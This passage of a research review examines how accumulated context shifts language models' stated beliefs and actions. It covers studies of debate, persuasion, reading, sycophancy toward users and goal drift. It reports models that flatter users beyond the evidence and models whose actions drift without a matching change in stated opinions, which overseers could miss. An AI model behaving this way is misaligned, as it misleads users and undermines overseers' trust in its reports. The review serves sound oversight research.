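The largest shifts in belief come from material that argues about the question itself. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after four activities. In debate, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or a question about safety. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds. In reading, a model received up to 80,000 words of political writing, and in research it searched the web and took notes. For reading and research, the questions were 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

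The researchers also measured behaviour by giving the model a task in which each action implied a position. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour. The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on relevant information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
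| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5's stated opinions barely changed after a research task, but about a tenth of its actions now implied a different position, which an overseer who only asked for its opinions would have missed. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour also changed more than its stated positions in debate. GPT-5-mini judged which position an action implied, so its errors may explain some of the difference.

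These percentages don't measure a belief gap, because they combine changes of mind justified by good arguments with unjustified ones. They also don't give the size of the changes in nats. On a separate 0-to-100 scale of agreement, debate moved GPT-5 an average of 29 points from its starting position and Claude Sonnet 4 about 19 points.

After reading a text, a model generally stated positions closer to that text's politics. The conservative philosophy given to Grok 4 was only in its context, and the model's parameters never changed, so a fresh copy would have shown no effect. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, begins by incorrectly describing the model as trained on that philosophy.

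If a model added up evidence sentence by sentence, as the running-sum account holds, hiding the most relevant sentences should have reduced the shift in its beliefs. Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question and found no consistent reduction. With 200 sentences hidden, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers on a selected set of questions after reading conservative texts. This suggests that the general outlook of a text matters more than its individual claims. However, the measure of relevance was crude, since a sentence can be evidence on gun control without resembling a question about it.

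### Agreeing with the user beyond the evidence

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily flattering the user. Sycophancy is the part of the movement that the evidence doesn't support. To isolate it, Atwell and colleagues asked models for the posterior in three versions of each prompt. The first gave no opinion, the second said that a named stranger expected the outcome, and the third said that the user did. They measured sycophancy as the difference between the last two. The table gives the average movements for models asked directly for a probability. The units are nats if the paper's logarithms are natural.

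| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every figure in the last column was statistically significant. The comparison assumes that a user knows no more than a stranger, which is reasonable for these prompts but wouldn't be if a user were describing their own workplace.

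Claude Haiku 4.5's extra 0.07 nats is small, but it is more than three times the shift in the running example. If a user gave an opinion on each of 67 documents, and each opinion added the same amount, the total would move a belief from 50% to 99%. Whether the effects add up this way is unknown, because each test used only one piece of evidence.

Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increased a model's error when the model had already over-reacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had under-reacted. The increase follows from the definitions, since raising a posterior that is already too high moves it further from the right value. When a model under-reacts, sycophancy can make it look more accurate because the two errors happen to cancel.

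In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) make a similar distinction between evidence and conversational pressure. Their benchmark tests how well a model tracks a simulated user's beliefs over 10 to 50 sessions, not whether the model's own beliefs drift. They tested seven models from 2024 on a sample of its 2,400 histories. One score is the proportion of sessions with new evidence in which the model revised its estimate of the user's belief, minus the proportion of sessions without evidence in which it did. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 3 8B 0.19.

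That score doesn't count any change smaller than 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. An estimate that shifted by 0.02 in the same direction every session would move 0.56 over 28 sessions, about the average length, and never count as a revision. Checks on single observations have the same weakness.

The benchmark's main finding is a trade-off between following real changes of mind and resisting drift. GPT-4o had the best score for following changes, 0.83, but only 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. This result is hard to interpret because the drift score falls when the model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's real belief, and it covers sessions in which that belief should hardly move. Any model gets full marks if the belief stays exactly still, but a model that correctly follows a slight movement gets a low mark, so the formula alone could produce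 the apparent trade-off.

### A sum, a levelling-off or a single jump

Suppose a model reads 50 similar items that each weakly support the same conclusion, and its belief moves 1 nat too far in that direction. The error could have built up in at least three ways. Each item could have added 0.02 nats. The error could have levelled off near 1 nat, as in exponential forgetting, if it shrank by a fifth and grew by 0.2 nats at each step. Or the first item could have caused the whole error.

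| Items read | Running sum (nats) | Levelling-off (nats) | Single jump (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A test at 50 items alone can't distinguish a running sum from a jump or a shift that levels off. Tests between 5 and 50 items can identify a running sum of this size, but a shift that closes half the remaining gap with each item is 97% complete by the fifth item and looks just like a jump. The difference matters because only the running sum becomes more dangerous as the record gets longer.

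Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 50 with a context that should barely move a belief. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each question came either alone or after a history of other questions with correct answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. In 15.3% of comparisons, the history changed the model's most common answer. (Some of these changes would have happened by chance, since each figure came from ten repetitions.)

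Lengthening the history from 5 turns to 50 produced a fitted change of about 0.2 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from zero. Temkit concludes that gradual Bayesian updating doesn't fit the data. The result counts against a large running sum, but some Bayesian updating also levels off. A Bayesian who starts with no idea how common "no" is and sees nine "no" answers in every ten moves by 1.6 nats after 10 answers, 2.0 after 50, and never more than 2.2.

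Such a learner would move towards the majority answer, and it is unclear whether the models did. Temkit describes a general shift towards "no", but the paper's formula, its worked examples and a separate test of the models' word probabilities all indicate a shift towards "yes". Under the formula, the probability of "yes" rose by 11 percentage points after mostly-"no" histories, 10 after balanced ones and 5 after mostly-"yes" ones. If these figures are right, the presence of earlier judgements mattered more than their content. The flat curve and the 15.3% hold whichever direction is correct.

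Another of Temkit's experiments fits this reading. It used conversations of 45 balanced turns and five skewed ones, with the skewed turns placed at the start, at the end or throughout. The questions were about code, and the models were two small ones, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. The shift was between 36 and 39 points in every case, and Temkit infers that any five skewed turns are enough. But 50 balanced turns alone had shifted the same models by 30 and 45 points on the same questions, an average of about 38, so the five skewed turns may have added nothing. Fifty factual questions, such as the capital of France, shifted GPT-4.1 Nano by only 5 points, which could be chance, and Llama by 18. Overseers should therefore compare a context both with no context and with unrelated text of the same length.

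The flat curve is also weaker evidence against very small shifts than it appears. Adding 0.02 nats to the log-odds moves a 50% probability by half a percentage point, but a 99% probability by only 0.02 points. In 88% of the comparisons that Temkit sorted by uncertainty, the model always gave the same answer without a history, so a drift of 0.02 nats per turn would hardly have shown in most of the data. Where the model had been most uncertain, the average shift was about three times as large, as expected if the log-odds moved by a constant amount. Word probabilities are a more sensitive measure, and the two small models differed on them. GPT-4.1 Nano changed little between 5 and 50 turns, but Llama's probability of "yes" rose by a further 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and 13 after mostly-"yes" ones.

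Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a finite level. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B in two kinds of conversation. In one, the model rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with them. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing.

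To estimate where it would settle, they fitted a line:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

The average change is zero when the divergence equals −a/b, which the paper calls the equilibrium. In the rewriting task, the slope b was −1.43 for Llama 8B, with an equilibrium of 20.4, and −1.05 for Llama 70B, with an equilibrium of 14.8. The paper interprets the negative slopes as evidence of a force that pulls the model back.

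A slope near −1 can arise without a restoring force. If each turn's divergence is an independent random draw around a fixed average, the expected change is the average minus the current value, so the slope is exactly −1 and the "equilibrium" is the average. A running sum would give a slope of zero over a long conversation, or −0.01 if it forgot 1% per step. The fitted slopes therefore show no sign of accumulation, but they are consistent with both a drift that settled and a difference that was there from the first turn. The rewriting task also had only eight turns, and in a series that short even a random walk usually gives a negative slope. The divergence measures differences in wording, so a model's belief about some question can change while its wording stays equally far from GPT-4.1's.

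Geng and colleagues did find that drift grew with longer exposure in some cases. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated positions in the first few rounds of persuasion, but their behaviour kept changing up to the tenth. Longer excerpts from conservative books generally changed more answers, up to the maximum length of 80,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Progressive books changed answers early in the reading or not at all.

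This is compatible with the flat curve in *AMEL*, because a longer book or debate contains new arguments about the question, while a longer list of verdicts on other people's code doesn't. But it doesn't establish that the model keeps a running sum of the evidence. The percentage of changed answers would also rise gradually if the model's belief on each question jumped once, at a different point for each question. A running sum can also produce a percentage that levels off, because the percentage stops rising once every answer that can change has changed.

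None of these studies can separate all three patterns. Separating them would require a record with known evidence in each item, and measurements of log-odds after 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 200 items. If the difference between two copies varies by about 0.5 nats, 100 pairs at each length would measure the average movement to within about 0.1 nats, which is enough to tell 0.10 from 0.67 nats at five items. Each question also needs its own plot, because jumps at different points can average into a smooth curve.

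The results are a poor guide to how later models will behave. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in *AMEL*, date from the first half of 2026, and developers have since released others. The effect of capability is also unclear. Temkit found that GPT-5.2 shifted about half as much as GPT-4.1 Nano, relative to the variation in each model's scores, while AIhub reports that more capable models often shifted more after debate and reading.

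### Remedies

Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns of the customer conversations, which lowered the average divergence from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. The simulated customers also kept to their role and goal better, with average ratings from a separate model, o1, rising from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell for Llama 8B, from 20.4 to 17.6, but rose for Llama 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall. Reminders suit goals because the overseers know what the goal is. For a disputed belief, they have no correct answer to restate, though they could restate the original evidence.

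Retrieval, which gives the model relevant passages from earlier sessions, has a similar limit. In *BeliefShift*, retrieval improved the score for following real changes of mind by an average of 0.09, but the drift score by only 0.02.

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match how often events happen. Atwell and colleagues first recalibrated the priors, then multiplied the odds of each posterior by the same factor that recalibration had applied to the odds of its prior. Correcting the priors alone made the models less consistent with Bayes' rule, while correcting both made them more consistent. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling from 0.62 to 0.61 nats for Llama 3.2 3B and staying at 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is expected because multiplying the odds by a factor adds the same amount to the log-odds with and without the user's opinion, so the difference between them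 stays the same. Recalibration of this kind acts like a change of prior, so it does not correct a shift in likelihood.

Retraining had a larger effect, although the researchers tried it only on Llama 3.2 1B. They fine-tuned one version on 600 of the model's own most consistent answers, and trained another to prefer the more consistent of two answers. The extra effect of a user's opinion fell from 1.16 nats to 0.12 in the first version and 0.41 in the second. But in the first version, the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model mostly stopped distinguishing the user from a stranger while its answers still shifted substantially in response to both. When the researchers averaged five answers to each question, the total effect of a user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77 nats in the first version and fell to 0.34 in the second.

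Temkit recommends judging each item in a fresh context, which removes the influence of earlier items. Where that costs too much, it suggests mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no". In a test on three small models, answers to mixed items showed no trend over the conversation but still differed from those in fresh contexts by an average of 12 points.

Using a fresh context for each item is harder when a belief should depend on the whole record. One solution is to have the model estimate the log-likelihood ratio of each observation in a fresh context, and to add up the estimates outside the model. Overseers could then inspect every estimate and run a CUSUM on the differences between the model's estimates and a human's. But small consistent errors in the model's estimates would again add up in the running sum.
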